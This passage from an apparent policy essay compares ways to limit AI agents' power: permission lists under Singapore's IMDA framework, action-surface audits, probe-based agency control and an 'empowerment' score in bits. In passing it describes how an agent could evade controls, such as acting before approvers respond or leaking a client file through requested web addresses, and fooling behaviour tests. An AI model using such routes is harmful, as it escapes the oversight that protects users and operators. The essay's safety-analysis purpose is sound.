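Official guidance for agents has mostly taken the third approach and looked at permissions. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) presents Singapore's framework as guidance to organisations. In the current version, from May 2026, IMDA lists factors, none of them an empowerment score, that affect how much damage an agent could do. They include its access to sensitive data and external systems, whether it can write as well as read, how many kinds of action it can take,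 how easily someone could reverse its actions, and how well its field of work tolerates mistakes.

An assessor can check most of IMDA's factors by reading the agent's configuration, and several cover things that empowerment doesn't measure. For example, an agent that can read medical records may be dangerous even if it cannot change them. The main weakness of a permission list is that one entry can cover almost any action. As IMDA notes, an agent with access to a computer and browser can do whatever a person could do with them, so the assessor would still have to work out what effects the agent could have.

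### Restricting actions or adjusting the model

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) makes a general case for regulating what agents can do. In Luuk's definition, an agent's control, or action surface, is the set of actions it is permitted and able to execute. Luuk argues that intelligence and knowledge have little effect on the world without control, and that an agent with enough control can do great damage without being intelligent. Luuk therefore wants policymakers to require audits of the action surface for AI systems with access to infrastructure, and independent approval for critical actions.

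A simulation supports part of the argument. Agents search for useful discoveries among many useless ideas, and a more intelligent agent picks a useful one more often. If it does so deliberately with probability β and otherwise guesses, its chance of success at each step is

β + (1 − β)r

where r is the share of ideas that are useful. When useful ideas are very rare, an agent with a β of 0.9 is at most nine times as fast as one with a β of 0.1. In a simulated digital environment its lead was 8.6 times. When Luuk added slow approval steps to 10 of the 100 possible discoveries, the lead fell to 2.8.

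Luuk concludes that approval steps hold back highly intelligent agents disproportionately. This is true of the ratio between agents' completion times, but largely because approval adds the same delay to a short time and a long one. If one agent needs one day and another needs nine, a ten-day approval process raises their times to 11 and 19 days. The faster agent goes from being 9 times as fast to about 1.7 times as fast, although both waited ten days. Luuk also acknowledges that the simulation isn't a model of real AI agents. Approval steps offer the least protection in purely digital settings such as automated money transfers, where an agent that gets past the controls can act before anyone responds.

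The practical case for limiting access doesn't depend much on the simulation. An agent without permission to make payments can't make them by mistake, however intelligent it is, unless it finds a way round the restriction. Luuk doesn't propose measuring the action surface in bits, but empowerment could help with the audits, because it would distinguish forty ways of querying one database from forty actions with different effects. Empowerment wouldn't measure the "blast radius", the overall damage that actions could do, which Luuk treats as a separate thing to limit.

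In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose measuring and controlling agency through a model's internal activity instead. They define agency by how rigidly a system holds its preferences, how far it operates without supervision and how persistently it pursues a goal. They would train a probe on examples of each property. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from the model's internal activity. A controller would then adjust that activity until the probe gave the desired reading. Regulators could require tests, set different limits for different industries or forbid agency above a certain level, and insurers could charge more for agents with higher readings.

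If this approach worked, an agent might find it harder to fool than tests of behaviour, because it would have to disguise its internal activity rather than its answers. Boddy and Joseph say that the approach still needs empirical validation. It also requires access to the model's internals, which a company using somebody else's model usually doesn't have. And the readings describe how an agent tends to behave, not how much it can affect. An agent with a low reading for agency could still trade if it had a broker's password, so a regulator would still need to check its permissions.

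### Narrower uses

Empowerment looks more useful for comparing configurations of one agent in a fixed test environment. The outcome variable, log and horizon are then the same for every configuration, so many of the arbitrary choices affect all the scores alike. METR likewise finds somewhat smaller errors when comparing models than when measuring each one. Take a copy of an online shop with 20 orders, where the outcome is which orders have received refunds by the end of a session:

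| What the agent may do | Possible outcomes | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Read orders only | 1 | 0 bits |
| Refund one order of any value | 21 | 4.4 bits |
| Refund any of five cheap orders | 32 | 5 bits |
| Refund any of the 20 orders | 1,048,576 | 20 bits |

The first and last rows are in a sensible order, but the middle two may not be. If one of the orders is worth $5,000, permission to refund a single order of any value could cost the shop far more than permission to refund five cheap ones. An assessor would have to report the largest possible loss alongside the score in bits. The missing evidence is an experiment on realistic agents that keeps the model the same, varies the permissions and compares the scores with the damage skilled testers do with each configuration. Someone would also have to show that the ranking holds outside the test shop.

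A company could also use a sudden rise in empowerment to detect that a change in permissions has had a larger effect than expected. IMDA recommends managing changes carefully because small ones can have an outsized impact in complex systems. For example, an agent that can already request any web address might gain permission to read a client's file. Neither permission alone gives it any influence over whether an outsider receives the file, but with both it can send the contents out by including them in an address it requests. Its empowerment over that outcome therefore rises from 0 to 1 bit. Two people could each approve one of the permissions without noticing their combined effect.

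The calculation would detect this only if the assessor included what outsiders receive. An overall score might hide it, since 1 bit is easy to miss beside the hundreds of bits in an agent's ordinary text. There is also no evidence yet on how often such an alarm would be wrong. Song and colleagues' login experiment compared valid and invalid passwords and didn't test a stream of ordinary changes. A better test would make many known changes to an agent's permissions, some harmless (such as adding a duplicate tool) and some serious, and count how many of each set off the alarm.

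In an audit, an empowerment test could check whether a list of permissions is accurate. If the list says an agent can't edit a database, the auditor could toss a coin before each of 20 trials and have the agent try to set a test field to "yes" for heads or "no" for tails. If the field matches the coin every time, the agent almost certainly has write access, because the chance of 20 matches by luck is about one in a million. However, one successful forbidden edit would be enough to reveal a fault this simple, and IMDA already advises companies to attempt disallowed actions before deployment.

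The measure adds more when a permission depends on a person's approval. A list of permissions shows the same entry whether the approver reads every request or clicks "accept" without looking. Suppose an auditor has the agent request test payments that the approver should refuse. If the approver lets 95% of them through, and no payment happens without a request, the agent still has 0.86 of a possible 1 bit of empowerment over each payment. If the approver lets half through, it has 0.32 bits. IMDA suggests monitoring how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond, so companies may already be collecting some of the data they would need.

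The auditor could learn most of this from the approval rate alone, which is easier to explain to a court. An empowerment score in bits might be more useful when an agent has many kinds of request and several approvers, whose decisions combine in ways that can't be seen from separate rates. To test this, researchers would have to plant faults, give one group of auditors a permission list and ordinary security tests, give another group empowerment estimates as well, and see whether the second group finds more of the faults.
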